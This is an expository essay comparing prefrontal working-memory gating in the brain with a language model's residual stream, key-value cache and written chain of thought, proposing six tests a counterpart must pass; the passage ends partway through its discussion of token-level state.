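# Residual Stream or Written Reasoning: Which Corresponds to Prefrontal Working Memory in a Language Model?

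## How the brain gates working memory and how a reasoning model writes text

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keeps a few items available for the current task. The basal ganglia, a group of nuclei at the base of the forebrain, learn from reward which items to let in and which to use. Does this working memory correspond to a reasoning language model's activations (the vectors of numbers it computes as it processes text) or to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer)?

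Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, cite a count of nine definitions of "working memory" in current use. They adopt the one that brought the term into cognitive psychology in 1960, which defines it as the processes that hold goals and subgoals in mind while a person plans and carries out complex behaviour. Prefrontal working memory is the small set of contents that the prefrontal cortex keeps available for the current task.

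### The prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia

Working memory has to keep its contents stable but also update them quickly. Someone carrying a phone number across a room must hold it steady while other sights and sounds arrive, and must drop it at once if a correction comes. A circuit that always admitted new input would lose the number at the first distraction, and one that never admitted any could not store the number at all. Gates solve this by controlling, case by case, what gets through. An input gate controls whether information enters working memory, and an output gate controls whether information already there guides behaviour.

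A well-known example of gating in machine learning is the long short-term memory network of 1997, which multiplies signals by learned gate values as they enter and leave a memory cell. In the brain, the basal ganglia are better suited to gating than dopamine, the chemical messenger to which some early theories gave the role. Many tasks require a person to replace one item while keeping another, but dopamine reaches the prefrontal cortex so broadly that, as Hazy and colleagues point out, it would probably act on all of it at once. The basal ganglia connect with the frontal cortex through many parallel loops, each of which could control its own patch.

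In *Making working memory work* (2006), Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank turned this into a simulation, the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia working memory model (PBWM). Earlier accounts of executive function tended to rely on a homunculus, an unexplained chooser that knows what is worth remembering. PBWM was designed to replace it with a learning process.

The model divides the prefrontal cortex into "stripes", clusters of interconnected neurons that are separate enough for one stripe to take in new content without disturbing the others. Each stripe has superficial layers, which represent a stimulus only while it is present, and deep layers, which can keep firing after it is gone, as neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex do during a delay. LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model*, a textbook chapter by the model's developers, attributes this sustained firing to receptor channels that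 prolong a neuron's excitation and to excitatory loops through the thalamus, a relay station that exchanges signals with the cortex.

A stimulus therefore always reaches the superficial layers as a candidate for working memory, but it reaches the deep layers only if the basal ganglia send a signal.

1. The striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, receives signals from nearly the whole cortex. For each stripe it contains Go units, which favour an update, and NoGo units, which oppose one.
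2. At rest, the output nuclei of the basal ganglia fire steadily and inhibit the thalamus. The gate is shut by default.
3. Go activity inhibits the output nuclei. This releases the thalamus from inhibition, and the thalamus excites the stripe.
4. The deep layers then take on the pattern in the superficial layers. If NoGo activity prevails, they keep what they had, or stay empty.

On this account, the cortex stores the content, and the basal ganglia only lift a brake, without transmitting the content itself. Helie, Chakravarthy and Moustafa (2013), in *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia*, describe a direct pathway from striatal cells with D1-type dopamine receptors to the output nuclei, and an indirect pathway from cells with D2-type receptors that passes through another nucleus first. The direct pathway corresponds to Go and the indirect pathway to NoGo. They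 also report estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 cortical neurons converge on a single striatal projection cell, which would let one gating cell draw on a very broad sample of the current situation. PBWM simplifies the rest of the wiring to one unit per stripe, which fires if Go exceeds NoGo by a large enough margin.

Output gating uses the same mechanism with a different set of stripes. In PBWM, each maintenance stripe typically has a partner that can drive attention or action, but the partner becomes active only when it receives its own Go signal. An item can therefore stay active in memory without influencing attention or action until the task requires it.

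Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, illustrate the division of labour with a task in which a person holds one letter and one symbol in memory, such as "O" and "%". When an "X" appears in a red frame, the output gate selects "O" rather than "%" for comparison, because "X" is a letter. A third gate, for motor responses, selects the answer "different". The red frame signals an update, so the input gate replaces "O" with "X" in the letter stripe, while the symbol stripe keeps "%". With a blue frame, the comparison would be the same, but "O" would stay in memory.

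LibreTexts' *Dynamic Updating of PFC Active Memory* presents a simpler task that shows what the network has to learn. Each trial tells the network to store a letter, ignore a letter, or, with no letter shown, recall the last one stored. The network must name the current letter on both store and ignore trials, so it still processes and responds to an ignored letter, but that letter must not replace the stored one.

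| Trial | Input gate | Held in the deep layers | Output gate | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store A | Go | A | shut | A |
| Ignore C | NoGo | A | shut | C |
| Ignore B | NoGo | A | shut | B |
| Recall | no new letter | A | Go | A |

The network starts with no information about what "store" and "ignore" mean, so it tries gating actions more or less at random, and dopamine corrects it. Dopamine reflects the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. A better outcome than expected produces a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the Go connections and weakens the NoGo connections. A worse outcome produces a dip, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the network lets B into working memory on the third trial. B overwrites A, the network answers "B" at recall, no reward comes, and the dip makes a Go response to "ignore" less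 likely next time. On a run where A stays in memory until recall, the burst strengthens the Go response to "store".

The decision that mattered happened three trials before the reward. In the current version of PBWM, a synapse that was active when a gating unit fired acquires a chemical tag, and the later dopamine burst or dip acts on tagged synapses. LibreTexts cites laboratory research in which such tags last up to 90 minutes. In earlier versions of the model, the dopamine system had to learn to recognise from prefrontal activity that something useful had entered memory. The developers dropped this less direct method because it was complex and prone to error.

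But the tag mechanism credits every gating action that preceded the reward, including useless ones. According to the textbook, a stripe can acquire "superstitious" habits if its gating happens to coincide with gating that actually helps. Several stripes let the network try several strategies in parallel, and a task with two items to track needs at least two. But each additional stripe adds to the combinations that the network has to sort out using reward. In simulations by Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, networks that could merge similar items into one stripe outperformed networks that could not, even when the latter had more stripes than there were items to store. Soni and Frank attribute the advantage to learning, because constantly reusing a few stripes makes credit clearer than occasionally using many. The network learns a gating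 policy that covers whether to store an item, in which stripe, and which stripe to read out when a response is due.

PBWM is a theory, and its own developers have questioned parts of it. Hazy and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the brain gates working memory at all, because recurrent networks without gates can learn some memory tasks, such as repeating a list just heard. They reply that those networks needed hundreds of thousands of trials and suit highly practised behaviour, whereas gating is for novel, multi-step problems such as mental arithmetic or planning a chess move. They also suggest, based on the anatomy of the thalamus, that the basal ganglia could mainly control output and a thalamic route independent of them could control what enters working memory to be maintained. For a comparison with language models, this wiring matters less than the core functions, which are to keep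 a small protected store and to select what enters it and what gets used, under a policy shaped by reward.

### From tokens to a chain of thought

Nearly all current reasoning models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

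The vector that travels up the stack at one token position is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads and writes. At the bottom it encodes little more than the identity of the current token, and at the top it determines the model's prediction of the next one. Each layer changes it by addition:

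$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{Attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$ at a given position. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP term is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer, and depends only on the vector at this position after the attention term has been added. Real models also rescale the vector before each step, which the formula omits.

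Layers only add to the residual stream, so information stays in its part of the vector unless a later layer deletes it by writing its negative, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They saw hints that some components do this, and suggest the reason is that space in the stream is scarce. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have had a chance to write to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Information persists this way from layer to layer at a single token position, and attention is needed to carry it to other positions.

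Attention works through heads, many of which operate in parallel within a layer. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x$ at each position: a query $q = W_Q x$, a key $k = W_K x$ and a value $v = W_V x$, where the $W$ matrices contain numbers learned in training. The query represents what the current position is looking for, the key what a position offers as a match, and the value what it hands over if the match succeeds. The head takes the dot product of the current query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ at every position up to and including its own, converts these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds a weighted blend of the values to the current residual stream:

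$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The letter task can also be typed out as text for a transformer to complete. At the recall instruction, a suitable head might produce a query that scores 4 against the key at the stored A and 1 against the keys at C and B. Leaving other tokens aside, the standard conversion (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) gives weights of about 0.91 for A and 0.05 each for C and B. Most of what the head writes therefore comes from the value at A, and the model can then produce "A". The distractors still contribute a little, whereas a shut gate would block them completely.

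In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) compare keys to the addresses that stripes provide, constructing a key to input gating, and constructing a query to output gating. Soni and Frank, who start from a model of the brain, likewise describe storage in their version of PBWM as resembling a system of keys and queries. Traylor and colleagues caution that any such analogy is limited, because a transformer can attend to any part of the sequence and so doesn't have the tight limits of human working memory.

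Attention in these models looks only backward, so a token's key and value never change once computed, and software stores them in the key-value cache. When a new token arrives, the model computes a query, key and value for it in every layer, adds the new key and value to the cache, compares the query with all the keys there, and blends the corresponding values. Without the cache, the model would reach the same result more slowly, because it would repeat all its earlier work at every step. The cache still carries information from earlier tokens to later ones by a route separate from the words themselves.

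At the last position, the model multiplies the final residual stream vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The cycle then starts again from the bottom layer, which receives only the token's identity as its new input. If the model gave "spider" a probability of 0.6 and "insect" 0.3, and the draw picked "spider", the input at the next position is "spider" and doesn't include either probability.

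A model generates a chain of thought, sometimes called a scratchpad, through this same loop, without a separate reasoning module. It writes intermediate text before its answer, and each token becomes input for the tokens after it. Work published in 2021 and 2022 showed that prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning improves their results. Developers now train reasoning models to write extended reasoning before they answer or act.

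Much of that training is reinforcement learning on final answers. The model writes complete responses to a problem with a checkable solution, such as a mathematics question. A program grades each final answer and assigns a reward. A policy-gradient algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers in its matrices) to make the token choices in well-rewarded responses more probable. As with dopamine in the letter task, the signal is a single number that arrives after the choices that led to it.

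In its pure form, this procedure never grades the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that it treats the written chain largely as it treats activations, because both change only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. Some developers also train the chain directly, by grading the reasoning steps or rewarding short chains. Even when the grade depends only on the answer, the same weights generate the answer and the reasoning, so training that changes the style of the answer can also change the style of the reasoning.

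### The two candidates

To correspond to prefrontal working memory, the residual stream or the written reasoning would need a gate as well as storage. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that working memory "cannot be reduced to a longer context window" (the span of text a model can attend to) because working memory selectively updates its contents and shields them from distraction. On that view, a transformer resembles the hippocampus, the brain structure that records episodes and relations, and would need to connect to a separate gated system.

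The first candidate is the model's internal activations, meaning the residual stream and the keys and values that carry its contents forward. The whole stream holds far more than the handful of items a person keeps in mind, so a more specific proposal picks out part of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes that a small, privileged set of representations supports report and flexible reasoning amid a much larger volume of automatic processing. It finds them with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation would change the model's tendency to produce each word, now or later. The part of the activations that the lens links to words is called the J-space. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), distinguishes the J-space from a scratchpad because a concept can be active in the J-space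 without the model writing it.

One example from that account is the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Answering it takes two steps, and the intermediate result, "spider", does not appear in the question. If the activations are the counterpart of working memory, "spider" should be present in them even when the model writes only "8". Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", an intervention known as a swap, should change the answer to "6". Removing the whole privileged set should make the model fail at problems with intermediate steps but not at routine ones, such as producing grammatical sentences. There should also be identifiable mechanisms, presumably among the attention heads and MLPs, that determine which concepts enter the set and which of them reach the answer.

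The second candidate is the written chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues define working memory as a store for intermediate results that further reasoning can manipulate, and argue that a transformer cannot solve hard enough problems unless its written chain serves as that store. Within a single pass, information moves upward through the layers and forward to later tokens, never back down, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out and reads it in again. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes the same idea as recurrence, with each intermediate token acting as a kind of state that the next step uses. On this view, sampling is the natural candidate for the input gate, since it determines what is written, and attention to earlier reasoning is the candidate for the output gate.

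The written-reasoning candidate makes its own predictions about interventions. If the chain says that the animal is a spider and an experimenter changes the word to "ant" before the model continues, the answer should change too. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives more general predictions for tasks that need many dependent steps. Replacing the chain with meaningless filler should lower accuracy to the task's ceiling, the best a model can do without a chain. Where a chain lifts accuracy above the ceiling, later tokens must depend on earlier ones, and longer problems must take more of these dependent steps. Once the chain is complete, a shallow computation should be enough to read the answer off it. These predictions don't require the text to be legible to a person or to describe the model's reasons accurately.

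The two sets of predictions overlap because a written word can affect the answer only through activations at its own position and, through the cache, at later ones. Finding "spider" in the activations after the model has written "spider" therefore doesn't show whether the activations or the text correspond to working memory. More informative experiments vary one channel while holding the other fixed. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of contrast. In one condition, the model generates a sentence, whose tokens return as input and may help it steer its own activations. In the other, the sentence is fixed and only the activations can change. For the spider question, the clearest test would be a conflict in which the written text says "ant" while "spider" is still active inside the model. The model should answer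 "8" if the activations function as prefrontal working memory and "6" if the text does.

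## Setting the tests a counterpart must pass

A model that answers "8" although its written text says "ant" is relying on its activations, but that alone wouldn't make them a working memory. Every answer also depends on the model's weights, which resemble long-term knowledge more than a phone number held in mind. Experiments on monkeys and people suggest six properties that a counterpart of prefrontal working memory should have:

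1. Persistence: it keeps a content through a delay and through distraction.
2. Selective replacement: one content can change while the others stay.
3. Causal use: later steps depend on the contents it supplies.
4. Learned admission: reward shapes the choice of what enters it.
5. Limited capacity: it holds few contents at once, and holding more has a cost.
6. Independence from output: it can work while the system produces no overt response.

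### Holding a location in mind

Most of the evidence for persistence comes from delayed-response tasks, in which an animal sees a cue, waits several seconds after it disappears, and then acts on it. *Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited* (Funahashi, 2015) traces this research to 1936, when Jacobsen found that monkeys with damage to both sides of the prefrontal cortex still knew the routine but chose between two covered food wells at chance. In 1971 Fuster and Alexander recorded single prefrontal neurons during such a task. Some fired faster throughout the delay than between trials, and Fuster later showed that this sustained firing was missing on trials where the monkey made an error.

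In these early recordings, the firing didn't differ with the position of the food, so it could have reflected alertness or effort. The experimenters also didn't control where the monkeys looked. As Wang points out in *Discovering spatial working memory fields in prefrontal cortex*, an animal that keeps its eyes on the right spot doesn't need to remember it.

Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic addressed both problems in 1989. Their monkeys had to keep looking at a central point while a cue flashed for half a second at one of eight positions. After a three-second delay, the point disappeared, and the monkey earned a reward by looking where the cue had been. About 80% of the delay-period activity depended on the cue's position. One neuron, for example, fired through the delay only when the cue had appeared at the bottom of the screen. When a monkey looked to the wrong place, the delay firing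 had usually faded or never appeared.

Holding information through distractions is a harder test than holding it across a delay. In a 1996 experiment by Miller and colleagues, which Funahashi's review describes, monkeys saw a sample picture, then up to five non-matching pictures, then the match. Half of the prefrontal neurons with delay activity responded selectively to the sample, and they stayed selective while the other pictures appeared. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, lost their selectivity for the sample when a new picture appeared. Researchers have recorded delay-period firing in many places, including the spinal cord, so a persistence test without distractors wouldn't single out the prefrontal cortex.

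The fixed gaze in the 1989 task is also the main evidence for independence from output, but the neurons could have been preparing the coming eye movement instead of storing the cue. Takeda and Funahashi separated these possibilities in 2002 by requiring monkeys, in one version of the task, to look 90 degrees clockwise from the cue. Only neurons that code the movement should shift their preferred cue position by 90 degrees in that version. They found that 86% of the position-selective activity followed the cue and 13% followed the movement.

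Written reasoning fails this test by definition, because a chain of thought is output. A model that writes down an intermediate result stores it in its behaviour, much as a monkey does when it stares at the remembered spot. The monkey experiments don't support exempting the chain as a private intermediate product and counting only the final answer as a response, because a held gaze is an intermediate product too, and the 1989 design deliberately removed it. Since written reasoning fails before anyone runs an experiment, a verdict against it should rest on other tests as well.

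### Replacing one item and using another

The closest human evidence for selective replacement comes from the task in which people hold one letter and one symbol and update only one of them. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank measured the effect of a gate having to change state between trials. Responses slowed when people switched between updating and keeping, between the letter and the symbol, or between "same" and "different". Two switches together slowed responses by less than the sum of their separate delays, which suggests that the gates work partly in parallel. Electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) showed a distinct signature for each kind of switch.

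The test needs at least two stored items. Kessler and Verschooren (2025), in *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings*, discuss an experiment in which people identified each letter as X or O but had to remember only letters in red frames. With one letter to remember, people responded faster to letters they had to store than to letters they had to ignore. Attending to a letter apparently put it into memory automatically, and the ignored letters then had to be cleared. With two letters to remember, one for each side of the screen, people responded more slowly to the letters they had to store. Kessler and Verschooren conclude that memory needs gating when it must track which item belongs to which context. A language model that overwrote its stored item with each new one could pass a single-item test without a gate.

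Testing for causal use requires an intervention, because neurons can carry information that the animal never uses. Funahashi and colleagues damaged the prefrontal cortex on one side in monkeys trained on the eye-movement task. The animals then missed remembered targets in the opposite half of the visual field. They performed almost normally after a 1.5-second delay but got worse as the delay lengthened to 6 seconds. They still looked accurately at targets that stayed visible, and their eye movements were as fast as before, so the damage had spared vision and movement.

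Tsujimoto and Postle argued in 2012 that such deficits may instead come from interference by earlier trials and a tendency to repeat old responses. Funahashi rejects this in a review, partly because temporarily inactivating a small prefrontal site disrupts memory for a few specific positions, which differ from site to site.

An ablation in a language model needs a control like the visible targets. For the question about the animal that spins webs, a suitable control is "How many legs does a spider have?" The model still has to retrieve a fact and write a number, but it no longer has to supply "spider". If the ablation impairs the model's answers to both questions equally, it has probably damaged something more general than working memory.

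A counterpart must also keep information available without always letting it drive behaviour. *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory* (Chatham, Frank and Badre, 2014) tested this with trials containing a letter, a symbol and a number. The number was a cue for whether the letter, the symbol or both mattered. When it came first, people could store only what they needed. When it came last, they had to store both items and then select what to use, which requires output gating. Trials in which both items mattered controlled for the amount held in memory.

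People responded more slowly when the number came last. When they also had to pick one of the two items, their slowest responses lengthened disproportionately, as if a gate sometimes opened late. Brain scans showed that the striatum was more strongly coupled to a region at the rear of the prefrontal cortex when the task required output gating. Activity in the prefrontal region predicted a person's average response time, while striatal activity and the coupling predicted how much the slow responses lengthened. These are correlations, but they fit the division of labour in PBWM. In monkeys, Lundqvist, Herman and colleagues found that neural information about a stored object rose just before the animal had to use that object (*Gamma and beta bursts during working memory readout*, 2018).

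Other findings complicate the striatum's part:

- Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A rapid theta network mechanism for flexible information encoding*, gave nearly the same task to 11 patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Rapid changes in synchrony between cortical regions predicted how well the patients filtered out irrelevant items. The electrodes rarely reach the striatum, so the result shows a cortical contribution without ruling out a striatal one.
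- *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* reports no increase in striatal activity when people switched from keeping an item to updating it, and some evidence against a role for any basal ganglia nucleus in that switch. The same work cautions that the comparison may not isolate the gating that PBWM describes.

The evidence that people select what to store and use is therefore stronger than the evidence about where in the brain the gate is. A language model shouldn't fail the test because it lacks a separate part that resembles the striatum.

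### Learning what to admit, and how much fits

Learned admission has the least direct support of the six. Much of the case comes from simulations such as PBWM. Soni and Frank also cite behavioural evidence that people adjust from trial to trial how readily they merge similar items, depending on reward. They cite evidence that dopamine in the striatum alters what people let into memory, and rodent experiments in which intervening on the striatum and thalamus affected maintenance, gating and switching.

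The test should change which contents earn reward, keep the inputs the same, and check whether different contents now enter the store. Showing that reward improves performance isn't enough, because a system can also improve by perceiving or answering better.

An early estimate put working memory capacity at about seven items, and later ones put it at three or four. In *Gamma and Beta Bursts Underlie Working Memory* (Lundqvist, Rose and colleagues, 2016), monkeys had to spot which coloured square in a sequence had changed. They were right 73% of the time with two squares and 56% with three.

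Theorists disagree about the form of the limit. A common experiment shows people several coloured bars at different angles, then shows one angle in grey and asks for its colour on a continuous colour wheel. "Slots" theories assume a fixed number of places, $K$. With $N$ items and $N > K$, the errors should be a mixture:

$$p(\text{error}) = \frac{K}{N}\, p_{\text{precise}} + \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right) p_{\text{guess}}$$

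With four slots and six bars, two thirds of the answers should fall close to the true colour and one third should scatter at random around the wheel. "Resource" theories assume that every item is stored but all share a limited supply, so each additional bar makes every answer less precise.

Soni and Frank simulated a network that combines the two theories by merging similar items. Two shades of blue can become one average blue, which loses some precision but frees a place for pink, and the network learned when this trade was worthwhile. They also note that differences in capacity between people depend largely on how well each person filters out distractors, and less on how many items they can store.

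A language model's counterpart to working memory doesn't need a limit of four items, because filtering or merging items well can change how many it holds. But the model should perform worse as a task requires it to hold more contents at once, even when it has plenty of room for other information. Testing the J-space for this limit means measuring how many concepts it can hold before the model loses or blurs some of them.

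### What happens during the delay

Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain holds an item in memory during the delay. On the older account, neurons that represent the item excite one another and keep firing until the item is needed, so the memory is lost if something interrupts the firing.

Lundqvist and colleagues argue that this steady firing is partly an effect of averaging over many trials. They recorded from 321 electrodes in two monkeys and analysed each trial separately. Gamma activity, a rhythm of 45 to 100 cycles per second, came in brief bursts at irregular times. Of 293 neurons, 71 carried information about the squares, and all 71 were at the minority of sites where gamma activity rose after a square appeared. In the computational model they were testing, a burst reactivates an item and temporarily changes the synapses, and these changes preserve the item until the next burst.

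This would also help to explain limited capacity. According to *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition*, the synaptic traces decay, so each item needs another burst before it fades, and the items have to take turns. If a trace lasted one second and each burst took a quarter of a second, four items could take turns before the first was lost. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

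According to the third account, a memory can last even without any activity specific to it. Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks published a synaptic theory of this kind in 2008. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* describes the proposed mechanism, in which raised levels of calcium and neurotransmitter leave synapses temporarily stronger after neurons fire. Ordinary recordings measure activity, so they would miss such a memory.

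Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour*, looked for these hidden states by "pinging" the brain with an irrelevant image. Thirty people memorised the angles of two striped patterns, then learned which one they would be tested on. The same bright image appeared every time during the delay, but the EEG response to it differed with the angle of the pattern people still needed. The response carried no detectable information about the pattern they could forget.

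In a second experiment, 19 people had to remember both patterns but knew which one the test would cover first. While they attended to that one, information about the other faded from the ongoing EEG. The ping made both patterns decodable. On trials where the attended pattern was easier to decode, people remembered it more accurately.

Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, dispute the view that a visual impulse, or "ping", reveals memories stored without ongoing neural activity. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, describe two explanations that remain open. The ping may disturb a silent network that stores the item, or it may make weak but continuous activity easier to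 detect above the noise.

Each account implies a different match in a language model.

| Account | What bridges the delay | If the activity stops briefly | What would match in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained firing | Continuous activity for the item | The item disappears | The content stays active at every token of the delay, and erasing it partway makes the model forget |
| Brief bursts | Occasional activity, with synaptic traces in between | The item can survive | The content becomes active when the model stores, refreshes or uses it, and a stored trace covers the gaps |
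| Silent storage | Synaptic traces alone | The item survives | Stored state, such as the key-value cache, keeps the content until a later token draws it out |

Suppose "spider" is active when a model works out the animal, undetectable for the next twenty tokens, and active again just before the model writes "8". These activations fail the persistence test under the sustained-firing account, but they could pass under either of the other accounts if an experimenter finds what carried "spider" across the gap. The measurements should come from single runs, because averages over many runs could hide such a gap.

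Since the dispute is unresolved, the persistence test should require only that the content survive distraction and remain usable, not that it stay continuously active. Any stored record could pass that test, so the forgetting result from the pinging experiments matters. When people no longer needed a pattern, its trace became undetectable. A store that keeps all past content equally available would therefore be a poor match, however reliably it preserved the useful content. Wolff and colleagues also hold that silent traces can only keep the results of mental work, and that transforming content takes activity. Even on their account, a silent store would be only part of a working memory used for reasoning.

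### Tests that are too loose or too strict

Almost any computer would count as having working memory if we tested only for persistence and causal use. A file on a hard disk, for example, is a poor model of the prefrontal cortex, yet it passes four of the six tests. It keeps its contents through distraction, and a program can replace one record and leave the rest, use the records in later steps, and do all this without displaying anything. The file fails the tests for limited capacity and learned admission, the latter because reward has no part in what the program saves.

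A useful test specifies a behaviour and an intervention, but not what the system must be made of. Requiring spiking neurons, dopamine or a loop through the thalamus would be too strict, because no language model has these and both candidates would fail before being tested. Requiring biological neurons would also exclude simulations of prefrontal working memory such as PBWM.

| Test | Too loose | Useful | Too strict |
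|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The content is still stored somewhere | The content survives distractors and remains usable | The same units stay active throughout |
| Selective replacement | New content can enter | One of two or more contents changes and the rest stay intact | Separate stripes of tissue hold the contents |
| Causal use | An experimenter can decode the content | Swapping the content changes the answer to match, and control questions survive | Damage has the same effects as a prefrontal lesion |
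| Learned admission | Reward improves performance | Changing what earns reward changes what enters | Dopamine trains a striatum |
| Limited capacity | The store is finite | Costs rise as the task needs more contents at once | The limit is four items |
| Independence from output | The final answer is missing | The content guides a later step without having appeared in any output | The system never produces output while it reasons |

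The tests apply to each candidate separately, on the same task where possible. If the activations pass some tests and the written text passes others, that doesn't show that the two together form a working memory, because two unrelated stores could produce the same results. Showing that they share the role requires evidence that contents move between them, for instance that the model writes down a result held in its activations and later reads it back to take the next step.

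## Tracing what lasts from one token to the next

Information can move between a transformer's activations and its text only along certain paths. Tracing one intermediate result along these paths shows which parts of the model can still use it a few tokens later.

### One result at layer 60

Suppose an 80-layer model processes the question about the animal that spins webs, and layer 60 adds "spider" to the residual stream at the question's last token. At that position, layers 61 to 80 can use it immediately, but layers 1 to 60 can't because they have already run.

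At the next token, the model starts again from layer 1. When a head in layer 61 attends to the question's last token, it reads the stream as layer 60 left it, "spider" included. A head in layer 20 can attend to the same position, but it reads the stream as layer 19 left it, before "spider" appeared. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal build this rule into their definition of a transformer in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. In simplified form:

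$$h_i^{\ell} = f^{\ell}\left(h_i^{\ell-1},\ \{h_j^{\ell-1} : j \le i\}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. It depends only on the outputs of the layer below at the same position and earlier ones. Each step therefore moves a result up one layer, even when it also carries it to a later token. "Spider" can travel across thousands of tokens this way, but it can never return to a lower layer.

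The result can return to layer 1 only by influencing which token the program samples, since that token enters layer 1 at the next position. Any token will do, not just "spider", if its choice depends on the result and the model can recover the result from it. A longer result, such as a seven-digit number, may take several tokens.

### Three steps in an 80-layer model

The rule matters most when a problem has several steps, each needing the result of the one before. Suppose there are three such steps and each takes 30 layers.

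| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing written | Layers 1–30 | Layers 31–60 | Needs layers 61–90, but the model ends at 80 |
| Second result written | Layers 1–30 | Layers 31–60 | Layers 1–30 at the next token |

Without writing, the model needs ten more layers than it has to reach the answer. Waiting doesn't help, because even a hundred tokens later, when the heads in layer 61 can still retrieve the second result, the model has only 20 layers in which to use it.

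If the model writes down the second result, the top 20 layers turn it into a token, and the third step starts at layer 1 of the next pass. The model could instead write down the first result and complete the other two steps in the next pass. One written result is enough for three steps, and two would be enough for six, so a chain of thought can work without listing every step.

A real model's layer count is only a rough guide to how much it can do without writing out intermediate steps. Each layer has its own weights, so layers 31 to 60 may never have learned an operation that layers 1 to 30 perform well, and the model can then do less than its layer count suggests. It can do more when a problem that people solve one step at a time has a parallel shortcut.

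*Ceiling of a Task* measured how far such shortcuts reach. Small transformers had to track a running product, which is equivalent to following an object through a series of rotations among 60 possible orientations. In a single pass, models with 2 layers stayed correct for about 8 rotations, those with 4 layers for about 30, and those with 8 layers for about 110. One layer handled several rotations, and doubling the depth nearly quadrupled the number a model could track. At each depth, that number levelled off as the inputs got longer. Depth limits how much serial work a model can do without writing out steps, but counting the steps in a person's solution is not a way to find that limit.

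*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure of this limit. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent computation between two points that people can interpret, such as written tokens:

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u \ \text{Depth}(f^u_\theta)$$

The maximum is over the interpretable points $u$, and $f^u_\theta$ is the computation that produces $u$ from the interpretable points before it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer if tokens count as interpretable and hidden activations do not. A longer chain of thought doesn't increase this depth, because the count restarts at each written token.

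### The cache survives, and the text can rebuild it

People often say that a language model's activations are wiped after every token, so that only the text survives. This is wrong about the part that matters here. Software can discard the residual stream vectors once a pass is over, but the key-value cache remains. The model can write "The answer is" and, at each of those words, still fetch "spider" from the cache in layer 61 and above. (Keys and values are projections of the stream, so they may not preserve everything that was in it.)

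A good counterargument is that the prompt, the written text and the weights determine everything in the cache. If the program deleted the cache halfway through an answer and ran the model again over the prompt and the text so far, it would get the same keys and values back, apart from small rounding differences, and "spider" would reappear at layer 60 of the same position. The prompt and text are therefore a sufficient state, meaning that anyone who has them and the model can continue the process without knowing anything else about the past.

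Merrill and Sabharwal use both kinds of storage in their proofs. They bound a transformer's computation time by simulating it on a machine that stores every key and value and scans them all at each step. They bound its memory use with a second machine that keeps only the input and the generated tokens between steps. This machine computes one token, clears its working memory, adds the token to the list and starts again. Both machines produce the same text, but the second takes longer because it recomputes the keys and values at each step.

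Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, make this sufficiency the basis of a general account of written reasoning. They describe generation as one function $\mathcal{M}$ that the program applies repeatedly to a growing sequence:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

$S_0$ is the user's input, and $\oplus$ appends the new token. Sampling is random, so they treat the random seed as part of the function. On their account, tokens are the only carrier of information between cycles, and the cache just avoids repeated work. They therefore consider "scratchpad" a misleading name, since a person's scratchpad supplements an internal memory.

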